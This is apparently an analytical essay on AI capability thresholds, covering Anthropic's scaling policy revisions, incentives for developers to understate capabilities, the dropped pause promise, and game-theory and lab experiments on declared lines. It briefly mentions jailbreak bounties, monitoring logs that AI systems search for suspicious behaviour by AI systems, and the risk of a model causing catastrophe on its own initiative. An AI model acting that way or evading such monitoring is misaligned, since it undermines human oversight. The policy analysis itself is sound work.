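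Anthropic's wording on known weapons changed in a small but important way. In June, it wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September, it judged in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the new model had them. That judgment came about 15 months after the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic couldn't rule out that a similar threshold had been crossed.

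If effective compute grew ninefold a year over that time, the zone of ambiguity covered roughly a 16-fold increase in effective compute, while Anthropic's old safety buffer covered only a sixfold increase. The comparison is rough, because the growth rate is only an illustration and Anthropic had reworded the threshold. The 16-fold figure is also based on how long Anthropic took to reach a judgment, and a sceptical government might still not be convinced.

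Novel weapons are now in a similar position to known weapons in 2025. Anthropic thought in June that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it could not replace rare experts. MCNAIR's outside review of the September decision found that the decision depended mostly on sessions in which experts and non-experts tested the model and found its strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance lacking. Such sessions can reveal weaknesses that a written test would miss, but a small group of people can't try everything that a well-funded team might. Anthropic had also redefined the novel-weapons threshold in May to fit the danger better, which makes findings from before and after the change harder to compare.

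The company's confidence had been falling for months before it announced in November that it had met the threshold for automated research. In August it rated the risk as low but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests. The September system card still described Mythos 5.1 as well below the company's human researchers. The November announcement doesn't contradict this, because the threshold now concerns the pace of progress instead of whether a single model can do a researcher's job.

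The manipulation result was ambiguous for a different reason. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test seemed too easy to distinguish between strong models. Like the high scores on biology tests, this score was weak evidence that the threshold had been crossed.

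### Does acting early make the exact line unimportant?

Defenders of precaution can argue that a developer who acts early enough doesn't need to know exactly where the threshold is. If safeguards are already in place when a novice has a 9 percent chance of success, it hardly matters whether the danger level is 10 percent or 12. A rough estimate of how much worse it is to wait wrongly than to act wrongly is also often enough. If waiting wrongly is ten times as bad, the developer should act once the probability that the model has crossed the threshold reaches about 9 percent. If it is 20 times as bad, the developer should act at about 5 percent. A developer who puts the probability at 30 percent would act in either case.

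Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 supports this argument, because the company found that it could put the safeguards in place alone and at a reasonable cost. If Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic lost some computing power and blocked some harmless questions, but it also gained practice. As the trial author writing for METR points out, safeguards deployed early can improve through testing and customer feedback, so they block fewer legitimate scientific questions by the time they are essential.

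Raising safeguards early is a sensible precaution, but it gives outsiders little evidence of danger. A developer following the 1-in-11 rule will act on a model that has a 10 percent chance of having crossed the threshold, and nine times out of ten such a model will not have crossed it. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case."

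A company can reduce this problem by publishing, along with its decision, its reasons and its estimate of the probability that the threshold has been crossed. It can also make a separate announcement if it later concludes that a threshold it was treating as crossed has actually been crossed. Anthropic did something close to this with CB-1, although a reader would have to compare two system cards to notice. These steps would stop people from mistaking a precaution for a finding, though they wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

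Weak evidence matters most at the higher tiers, where acting early has larger downsides. According to Anthropic, a RAND report on the security of model weights concluded that protection against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A company that had to pause until it had such protection might lose years. If rivals carried on, the pause would also prevent less harm, so delaying the safeguards would be less of a mistake. If acting too early and acting too late became equally bad, the company would need at least a 50 percent chance that its model had crossed the threshold to justify acting, and the threshold's exact location would matter again. At that level the company would also need governments to act with it, and they may ask for much stronger evidence than it needed to protect its own model.

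## Pressure on those who judge the threshold, and policies with fewer fixed tiers

Under a tiered policy, a company may have no extra obligations if it judges a model to be just below a threshold, but may have to pause development if it judges the model to be just above. This gives the company an obvious reason to prefer the lower judgment, whether or not the danger jumps at the threshold. In the earlier invented example, society loses very little if the safeguards arrive slightly early or late. But the company pays for them while other people get most of the benefit, so crossing the threshold makes a large difference to the company.

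### What taxpayers do at a cliff

Economists call this kind of cliff a notch. Suppose people pay 5 percent of their income in tax if they earn up to 300,000 rupees, and 7.5 percent of their whole income if they earn more. Someone who earns 300,000 keeps 285,000, while someone who earns 301,000 keeps only 278,425. Anyone who earns more than 300,000 but less than about 308,000 would take home more by earning exactly 300,000.

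Pakistan's income tax once had notches like this. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, studied the country's tax records and found that unusually many people reported incomes just below the cut-offs and unusually few just above, a pattern called "bunching". The notches distorted behaviour a lot even though most of the taxpayers who would have gained by earning slightly less did not respond, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the notch or couldn't easily adjust their income.

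Taxpayers can respond to a tax threshold by earning less or reporting less. An AI developer can likewise stop training a model before it reaches a capability threshold, which is roughly what the policy's designers want, or it can test the model less thoroughly and interpret ambiguous results as showing that the model is below the threshold. The developer can also change the threshold itself, which a taxpayer can't do.

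Some invented figures show how the size of the consequence matters. Suppose a company must act once AI progress reaches twice its normal pace. Understating the pace by d costs the company 1,000d² million dollars in lost credibility and risk of exposure, so small understatements are cheap and large ones are expensive. If crossing the threshold costs C million dollars, the company gains by understating whenever

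d < √(C/1,000)

If crossing the threshold costs 10 million dollars, the company is tempted to hide a true pace of up to 2.1, and if it costs a billion, up to 3. A cost 100 times larger makes the range of tempting cases ten times wider.

Replacing the cliff with a slope would not remove the temptation to understate the pace. Suppose the same billion dollars of burden builds up evenly as the pace rises from 1 to 3. The company then saves $500 million for each point by which it understates the pace, and it does best by understating every figure by 0.25. If all paces between 1 and 3 are equally likely, the average understatement is the same as with the cliff. But outsiders who understand the incentive can correct for a slope by adding 0.25 to every figure. They can't do this with a cliff, because a reported pace of just under 2 could mean a true pace of anything up to 3.

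### Pressure inside Anthropic

Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, has described this pressure at the company. Its leaders thought models had a reasonable chance of crossing, within about two years, the old policy's two highest thresholds, which were for helping state weapons programmes and for dramatically accelerating AI research. Most people understood the policy to require security against state-backed attackers by the time they did, and Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years.

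Declaring that a model had crossed either threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky also expected a declaration to bring little public benefit, because in the zone of ambiguity a company's evidence is too weak to persuade others to act. He felt "distortive pressures" on the company's risk assessments to find that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities and that its safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

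Karnofsky's account is good evidence that the pressure existed, since it is unflattering to his employer. It is weaker evidence that the calls were reasonable, because he had been arguing for the rewrite for about a year and outsiders have too few cases to check. Kleven and Waseem could find bunching because they had a whole country's tax records. For AI there are only scattered near misses, such as Claude Opus 4.5's 1.97 against a warning level of 2, and a single score just below a line doesn't prove bunching.

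Anthropic has also acted against the incentive at least once, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 even though the model's result in the planning trial was within the acceptable range. Those safeguards were a much smaller burden than a pause would have been, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company would have judged the higher thresholds.

The same sudden jump in requirements can also make a company work harder. Karnofsky believes that without something like the old policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. That work needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership helped to secure it. Preparing for the next tier went worse because the requirements were so far out of reach. Staff could either try projects that were unlikely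 to succeed or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline didn't come soon. Karnofsky concluded that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable.

### Lines that moved

Anthropic has changed its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them several times, and its changelog gives a reason for most of the changes.

| Version | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | The autonomous replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | The original level of ability did not call for ASL-3; the threshold had been a stopgap |
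| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A single AI research threshold replaces two | None in the changelog, which links to a general announcement |
| 3.1, April 2026 | New details on how to apply the research threshold | To reflect the original intent better |
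| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the novel-weapons threshold | To track the threat better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Steady progress does not meet the research threshold, even if it would be much slower without AI | A steady trend may simply continue instead of accelerating |

The reasons are plausible, but some of the timing is awkward. Anthropic relaxed the ASL-3 security standard on May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. Until then, the only insiders explicitly excluded from the threats the standard covered were those working for highly sophisticated states. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about whether the standard was meant to stop skilled employees with authorised access, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. The change makes sense for weapons, where the main worry is that many people will jailbreak a model,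 but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before the standard came into use.

Anthropic had little to gain from avoiding the lower research threshold that its February 2026 rewrite dropped, since crossing it would have changed little in practice. The change looks worse at first because, earlier that month, Anthropic had found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. The rewrite also dropped the promise to make an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable. It kept only a higher threshold, which GovAI describes as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

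The research threshold has since become harder to meet in one way and easier in another. Progress must now be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI, which is probably a higher bar than the 2018–2024 average. But the threshold can now be met if the company expects a doubling, even if it has not observed one.

### Learning or evasion?

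Companies will revise a threshold as their models get close to it, whether they are learning or dodging their own rules. Models near a threshold show whether its wording makes sense, but they also make it burdensome to follow. Awkward timing is therefore a reason to examine a revision more closely, but it doesn't prove that the company is dodging its rules.

If every revision made the rules easier to satisfy, evasion would be the better explanation, but Anthropic's record is mixed. It added thresholds for AI research in 2024, for state weapons programmes in 2025 and for sabotage by AI systems in 2026. But version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations, without explaining why. GovAI suggests that Anthropic may now think these risks unlikely to be catastrophic. New thresholds also constrain a company little while its models are far below them, so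 they are weaker evidence against evasion than a tightened threshold that a model is about to reach.

The most useful check would be to judge the same model under both the old and new wording of the threshold and publish both results. If the results agree, the revision made no difference for that model. If the model crosses only the old threshold, readers know what the revision allowed and can decide whether the reason for the revision is good enough. A company could also apply a new definition only to models it has not yet tested.

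Anthropic does at least announce its revisions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the new thresholds for research and novel weapons near the start. But nobody outside the company's governance has to approve a change. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

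Anthropic declared the research threshold met in November 2026, four months after it revised the definition in July. This is the best evidence that the revision was not meant to avoid that finding, though by November the finding no longer committed the company to a pause.

### How the new policy works

According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February mainly because it feared that a company pausing alone would let less careful rivals take the lead, and because it thought the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed. Karnofsky adds that the old policy was meant to do three jobs at once: set out what would make AI safe worldwide, assess the company's own risks, and push the company to improve its safeguards. The new policy has a separate part for each.

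The part about worldwide safety is a table. Each row starts with a capability threshold, followed by Anthropic's own plans and then its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. At the automated research threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument for each of these claims:

- Nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, is significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it.
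- The same is true of the company's own insiders, up to the chief executive.
- The model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe on its own initiative.

Anthropic thinks the first of these thresholds would probably require security at about level 4 on a RAND scale. That level is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing a model's weights, and the old policy treated it as a future requirement. Anthropic's own plans for the same threshold are more modest and include experimental security projects, stronger tests of its safeguards, and logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems.

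The policy now requires a strong argument instead of listing controls for future tiers, as earlier versions did. Anthropic found such lists "overly rigid" because nobody knows in advance which controls will work best. A developer can now use a security method that nobody had thought of when the policy was written. However, outsiders may disagree about whether an argument is strong, whereas they can see when a listed control is missing. Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties judge the arguments of all frontier developers.

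Risk Reports do the second job. In each, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards, discuss whether it has crossed any thresholds, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must acknowledge significant risks from its models even if rivals' models would pose similar ones. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. At least 200 employees see the full text, so many people could object if the public version were misleading.

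The push to improve safeguards now comes from Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company does not treat as hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding them. The deadline was January 1, 2027, and the company had only "moderate confidence" of meeting it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran between April and September.

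This goal was specific, and Anthropic met it early. But the company graded its own result, and meeting the goal didn't require it to hold back a product. The Roadmap won't really be tested until a goal conflicts with a release. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals simply because it can't achieve them.

The new policy also dropped language implying that Anthropic would pause whenever it could not keep risks acceptable. The company now promises delays only in certain situations that depend on its competitors, though in April it added that it might pause in others. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals did not match them, and now starts from weaker ones that it may strengthen if they do.

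### What is still yes or no

The new policy has fewer fixed tiers, but it still depends on thresholds. The table lists named capabilities, and crossing the research threshold can trigger a mandatory outside review. Anthropic must also decide whether an argument is strong enough and whether to deploy the model. It can make deployment more gradual by releasing a model in stages, but each stage still requires a yes-or-no decision.

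Some of the pressure has therefore moved from judging whether a model has crossed a threshold to judging whether the argument for its safety is good enough. The chief executive and one of his officers are the first to judge that argument. They may find it easier to accept a weak argument than to dismiss a high test score, because a weak argument leaves them no number to explain away.

The dispute over the research threshold in late 2026 shows that a threshold can distort reporting even without a promise to pause. Anthropic said in its August report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. The central estimate in that version was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it found it "plausible" that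 the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

The public statement may well have been true. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. But in the statement Anthropic said only which side of the threshold it thought it was on, not how close it was. A sharp threshold tends to hide that information.

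The true figure is also very uncertain. Most of METR's team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) took METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Four days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. With estimates this rough, reasonable people could have declared it met months earlier or later.

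Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, which matter especially because Anthropic based its November finding on what it expected from such models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. thezvi thought the Trust should request one next time.

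Anthropic announced its finding in the filing for its public share sale, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. The sale began nine days later and raised more than 81 billion dollars, valuing the company at 1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A one percent fall in that valuation would be 15 billion dollars, so a finding that frightened investors could have been expensive even without a pause. But Anthropic also had a strong reason to disclose, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. The finding may have become easier to make because Anthropic had dropped the pause, because the share sale made it risky not to disclose, or because the evidence had changed.

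### The dropped promise to pause

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. GovAI reports two versions of the complaint. One is that the company let its promise to pause look more binding than it was, and the other is that the promise was stronger than the company now suggests.

The history of the policy's escape clause partly supports the critics. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency," such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in 2024, included a much broader clause in a footnote. It said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also make the case to the US government for regulation. Someone who trusted the 2023 policy had good reason to think that ordinary competition would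 not excuse Anthropic from pausing. By late 2024, that was harder to believe.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that a pause by one company was never the main purpose. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. This concession is fair, because a right to change the promise gives people little warning if they don't expect the company to use it. Anthropic also says it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead. If so, it withdrew the promise before having to keep it. That is better than ignoring a rule that required it to stop, but people who had supported or joined the company because of the promise still lost something.

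GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first. They worried that it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation. A pause would also have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and a Risk Report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies deployment would not cause the same alarm. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

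GovAI came to support the change after comparing three options for Anthropic. The company could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise formally but rely on the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little to the risk. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and publish more about its risks. GovAI considers the third option the best. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards.

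Another option was to keep the consequences and let someone else judge the threshold. Similarly, governments that find taxpayers bunching below a cut-off can audit their returns without abolishing the tax. Anthropic says no established organisations do this kind of review, and GovAI replies that the company could help create them. METR's work in 2026 suggests that an outside group can get enough access to reach its own estimate, even if Anthropic still controls how much of the evidence the group can publish.

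An independent judge would reduce the bias Karnofsky described but would not answer his other objection. He thinks a long pause by Anthropic alone would do little good even if a model had crossed the threshold, because some rivals would treat it as an opportunity. If he is right, more accurate findings would more reliably trigger a pause that does little good. The case for dropping the promise therefore depends more on how rivals would behave than on the pressure to misjudge.

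Anthropic has not ruled out slowing down. Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," but he now wants the industry to go slowly enough to stay safe. Eadicicco reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November, which is some evidence that a company can hold back without having promised to. But Anthropic chose when to pause, and the old promise was meant to apply when it might badly want to continue.

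## Whether a declared line helps rivals cooperate when harm is smooth

If a pause by one company does as little good as Karnofsky fears, a threshold does much more good when it leads several developers to act together. A payoff threshold can help them do so, because the jump in harm there gives each of them a selfish reason to stay below it. A declared line gives them no such reason, since the harm just above it is about the same as just below. It can still help rivals cooperate, but only if they deal with each other repeatedly and can respond when one of them breaks the agreement.

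### A game with five developers

Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to adopt a safeguard. Each adoption lowers the adopter's payoff by 3 and raises the payoff of each of the five by 1, because an AI disaster would hurt them all. When k developers adopt it, each adopter gets k − 3 and each of the others gets k.

If all five developers adopt the safeguard, each gets 2, compared with 0 if none do. But a developer that drops out saves 3 and loses only 1, so it gains 2 whatever the others do. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if the developers play once and care only about their own payoffs, none of them adopts the safeguard.

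Now suppose the five announce that every model above a certain capability must have the safeguard. The announcement doesn't change these payoffs. The declared line achieves nothing because a developer still gains 2 by dropping out.

A payoff threshold does change the payoffs. Suppose every developer loses 10 unless at least four have the safeguard. If three have already adopted it, a fourth gets 4 − 3 = 1 by joining them and 3 − 10 = −7 by staying out. It gains 8 by adopting the safeguard, so nobody has to force it. Cooperation can still fail, because a developer that expects the others to stay out can't prevent the loss alone and will stay out too. The fifth developer may also leave the work to the other four. But the developers now mainly need confidence that enough others will adopt the safeguard, and they can build that by talking.

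### When the game repeats

Real developers release new models every few months, so they can respond to what their rivals did last time. Suppose each adopts the safeguard as long as all the others do, and drops it for good after any breach. Let δ be the value a developer puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Keeping the agreement brings 2 in every round, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings 4 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping it is at least as good when

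2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 1/2

A developer that values the next round at least half as much as this one therefore has a selfish reason to cooperate. A developer that expects to win the race soon may not have one, because it has little to fear from what its rivals do later.

Repetition makes cooperation possible, but the developers must still agree when it begins. Let b be the benefit of each safeguard to each developer, and suppose it grows smoothly as models become more dangerous. If the developers treat b as fixed from a given point onwards, the same calculation shows that they can sustain cooperation when

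δ ≥ (3 − b)/4b

| Benefit of one safeguard to each developer (b) | Each developer's gain per round if all five adopt | Lowest δ that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 |

The values in this table change gradually. Developers with a δ of 0.75 could agree to start cooperating when b reaches 0.75, 1 or 1.5, and any of these agreements would hold once everyone had accepted it.

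They get into trouble if they assume different starting points. Suppose two of them think the duty begins at 0.75 and three think it begins at 1. When b is 0.9, the two with safeguards each get 2 × 0.9 − 3 = −1.2, while the other three each get 1.8. The two will conclude that the others are cheating, even though the others believe they are keeping the agreement. If the two retaliate, cooperation may end before b reaches 1.

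A declared line can prevent this dispute by fixing when the duty starts and making a breach easy to define. A developer has broken the agreement if its model is past the line without the safeguard. The line doesn't have to be in the best place. A line at 1 instead of 0.75 gives up some benefit between those points, but much less than never cooperating would.

### Experiments with a real threshold

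The best-known experiments on this kind of problem use payoff thresholds. In a 2008 study by Milinski and colleagues, groups of six students received €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account fell short of €120, everyone risked losing the money they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 percent, but nearly all failed when it was 50 or 10 percent.

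The incentives explain much of this. A player who gives a fair share of €20 keeps the other €20 if the group succeeds. A player who gives nothing in a failing group keeps €4 on average at a 90 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €36 at 10 percent. The target was clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk, and even then the players had to coordinate without talking to each other.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten and let them communicate. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each group member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding.

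When the students knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than promised. When the students knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached it. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups bought about 77 chips on average, and none of the 20 groups avoided the loss.

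The two researchers then narrowed the range in steps. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted where cooperation would break down. Within the uncertain range, one more expensive chip brings its buyer €0.05 plus a slightly better chance of avoiding the €15 loss:

0.05 + 15/(width of the range)

The chip costs €1, so buying it is in the player's own interest only if the range is narrower than about 15.8 chips.

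| Possible thresholds | Buyer's gain from one more €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The break came between a range of 10 and a range of 20, as the theory predicted. In every row, full cooperation would have left the players better off as a group, so they were responding more to their own incentives than to the group's.

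Uncertainty does less damage when people play repeatedly. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six. With a known threshold of $120, groups had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240, they had a 42 percent chance. Some groups got a surprise warning halfway through that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 made no real difference. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61 percent, but with only ten groups per version, that increase could have been luck.

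Groups that got the narrower warning could have eliminated the risk of disaster by giving $132, or $22 each, but only two of the ten did. Proposals across these groups centred on $120, the middle of the range, which leaves a 50 percent chance of disaster. The average group gave $124, almost exactly what the researchers' model predicts for self-interested players. The prominence of $120 may therefore have had little effect on contributions, though perhaps people do settle on a prominent number even when a slightly higher one would be much safer.

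### Why these results don't carry over to declared lines

The students in these experiments cooperated when they knew where the threshold was, but that threshold was a point where their payoffs changed. With a known threshold of 150 chips, a player who held back one expensive chip saved 95 cents and could lose €15. AI developers can know exactly where a declared line is without facing any such loss for crossing it, so the experiments don't show that declaring a capability threshold would lead them to cooperate.

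Declaring a line also doesn't turn an uncertain payoff threshold into a known one. Suppose automated AI research becomes catastrophic at some level, but nobody knows which. Developers could announce a line in the middle of the plausible range, but the level at which catastrophe occurs would be as uncertain as before. The students in the uncertain game could similarly propose targets, which everyone in their group could see. Of these students, 29 percent proposed 200, the only target that would have made the group safe. Then 82 percent gave less than they had pledged.

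The experiments support efforts to locate any real thresholds more precisely. They also suggest that knowing how bad a catastrophe would be matters less, since the students cooperated just as well when the size of the loss was uncertain. However, locating a dangerous level of AI capability to within about 10 percent would take far better evidence than anyone has now.

### Targets with no payoff threshold

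Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, tested a case closer to smooth harm. They ran the chip game without a threshold, using another 100 students, and compared the results with those from 2012. Every extra chip helped the group by the same amount. The group did best if everyone bought all ten of their cheap chips, for a total of 100 chips.

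The students had little trouble finding this target, with 63 percent proposing exactly 100 and 65 percent pledging exactly their share of ten. But the average group bought only 49 chips. Forty-two percent of the students bought none, and only a third gave as much as they had pledged. The correlation between students' pledges and their purchases was almost zero.

The students also used their pledges differently. With a known threshold, 71 percent said they had pledged mainly to signal what they would really do or to build trust. Without a threshold, 32 percent said so, and 48 percent said they had pledged mainly to get others to contribute. Only 8 percent of students without a threshold strongly trusted the other players to keep their word, compared with 47 percent with a known threshold.

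These results fit the one-round version of the five-developer game, where a declared line changes nothing. Groups did buy about half of the best total, but the cheap chips cost their buyer only five cents each after the payout. Every group could propose targets, so the experiment can't show whether groups without a target would have done even worse. It also had only one round, so nobody could respond to a broken pledge.

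Experiments that state a minimum contribution come closer to isolating the effect of the line. Galbiati (2008), in *Obligations and Cooperative Behaviour in Public Good Games*, kept the financial incentives the same and varied only the stated minimum. The minimum significantly affected how much people gave, but it could not stop contributions from declining over time. Unexpectedly raising the minimum revived contributions for a while, and lowering it did not change the decline.

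Galbiati and Vertova (2007) found a likely reason why a stated minimum works. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to. A stated minimum affects what they expect of each other, and it also seems to make some people more willing to contribute for its own sake. A declared line could have the same effects on developers that would accept a safeguard if they thought their rivals would. It would do little to persuade a developer that wanted to free-ride, and conditional cooperators stop contributing once they notice free riders.

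Whether a declared line helps rivals cooperate appears to depend on punishment. In *Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods*, Kroll, Cherry and Shogren let groups vote on a contribution rule. Voting alone did not increase cooperation, but contributions rose significantly when voters could punish people who broke the rule. Although punishing was costly, these groups still ended up better off than groups that could only vote.

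Milestones may help too. According to Hurlstone and colleagues, a later experiment by Milinski's team required groups to reach an intermediate threshold by the middle of the game, which modestly improved their chances of reaching the final one. But payoffs in that game depended on reaching the final threshold, so the experiment doesn't show whether milestones help when harm is smooth.

Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that agreeing on a collective target matters less than agreeing on how to enforce it. Their main example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made joining worthwhile for each country as long as enough others joined. In the five-developer game, any penalty above 2 on a developer without the safeguard would have the same effect, even in a single round.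 Governments could impose one by refusing to buy from such a developer. This would be much better than the threat in the repeated game, where all the developers become reckless to punish one reckless rival.

Penalties also need a declared line. A government that refuses to buy unsafe models has to tell companies in advance which models it means. But the experiments suggest that the line achieves little without the penalty.

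### Focal points

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can coordinate on a choice whose only special feature is that everyone expects everyone else to make it. He called such a choice a focal point. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) gives the example of a dozen strangers flown to Paris, who will each receive a million dollars if they all meet on Sunday at noon. They have no way to agree on a place, but there is a good chance they will all go to the Eiffel Tower.

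Jaeger and Jaeger also apply the idea to speed limits. Many European cities have a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, rather than 47 or 53, because 50 is a round number. A single limit for everyone also works better than separate limits for skilled drivers and powerful cars, because drivers can predict what others will do. For the same reason, rival AI developers might prefer one line to a finely graded scale of safeguards, even if the scale would match a smooth risk more closely. They can also tell more easily that a rival lacks a safeguard than that its safeguard is slightly too weak.

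Nobody in Paris gains by going to the Louvre while the others wait at the Eiffel Tower, so the meeting place needs no enforcement, but a driver in a hurry does gain by speeding. Developers are more like drivers, at least in the one-round game. If they play repeatedly, accepting the common line can become the best choice for each of them, and the line then needs less enforcement.

### The two-degree target

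The goal of limiting global warming to 2°C is the most prominent real example of a line that may not mark a jump in harm. Jaeger and Jaeger traced the number to the economist William Nordhaus, who suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than 2 or 3 degrees would take the climate outside the range of the last several hundred thousand years. He called his method of setting standards "deeply unsatisfactory."

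In 1995, a German advisory council reached a 2-degree limit on warming by a similar route. It took the warmest global average of the last interglacial period, 16.1°C, and added half a degree of tolerance to get 16.6°C. The average was then 15.3°C, which left room for 1.3 degrees of further warming. Adding the roughly 0.7 degrees of warming since pre-industrial times gave 2 degrees. A full degree of tolerance would have made the limit 2.5 degrees. The European Union's governments adopted the 2-degree limit the following year, and the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 spread it worldwide as "the scientific view."

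Jaeger and Jaeger compare three justifications for the 2-degree target. One is that catastrophe begins at about 2 degrees, but the evidence they review supports several limits. Another is that 2 degrees gives the best balance of costs and benefits. In Nordhaus's later model, the best balance was at about 3.5 degrees, though other plausible assumptions make 2 degrees look reasonable. Jaeger and Jaeger prefer the third justification, that the target is a focal point. It is a simple number, people find temperature easier to grasp than the concentration of a gas, and no other target was as prominent in 2010.

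Climate scientists have since supported part of this view. *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target* (Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, 2015) found little evidence of a single global threshold between a safe climate and a dangerous one. Many physical changes, such as the warming of the hottest days, rise roughly in line with the global average temperature. Harm can rise much faster, because the number of very hot days increases about sixfold at 1 degree of warming and more than twentyfold at 2 degrees. Some parts of the climate, including the Greenland ice sheet, may still have tipping points, but scientists know more about the effects of crossing them than about where they are.

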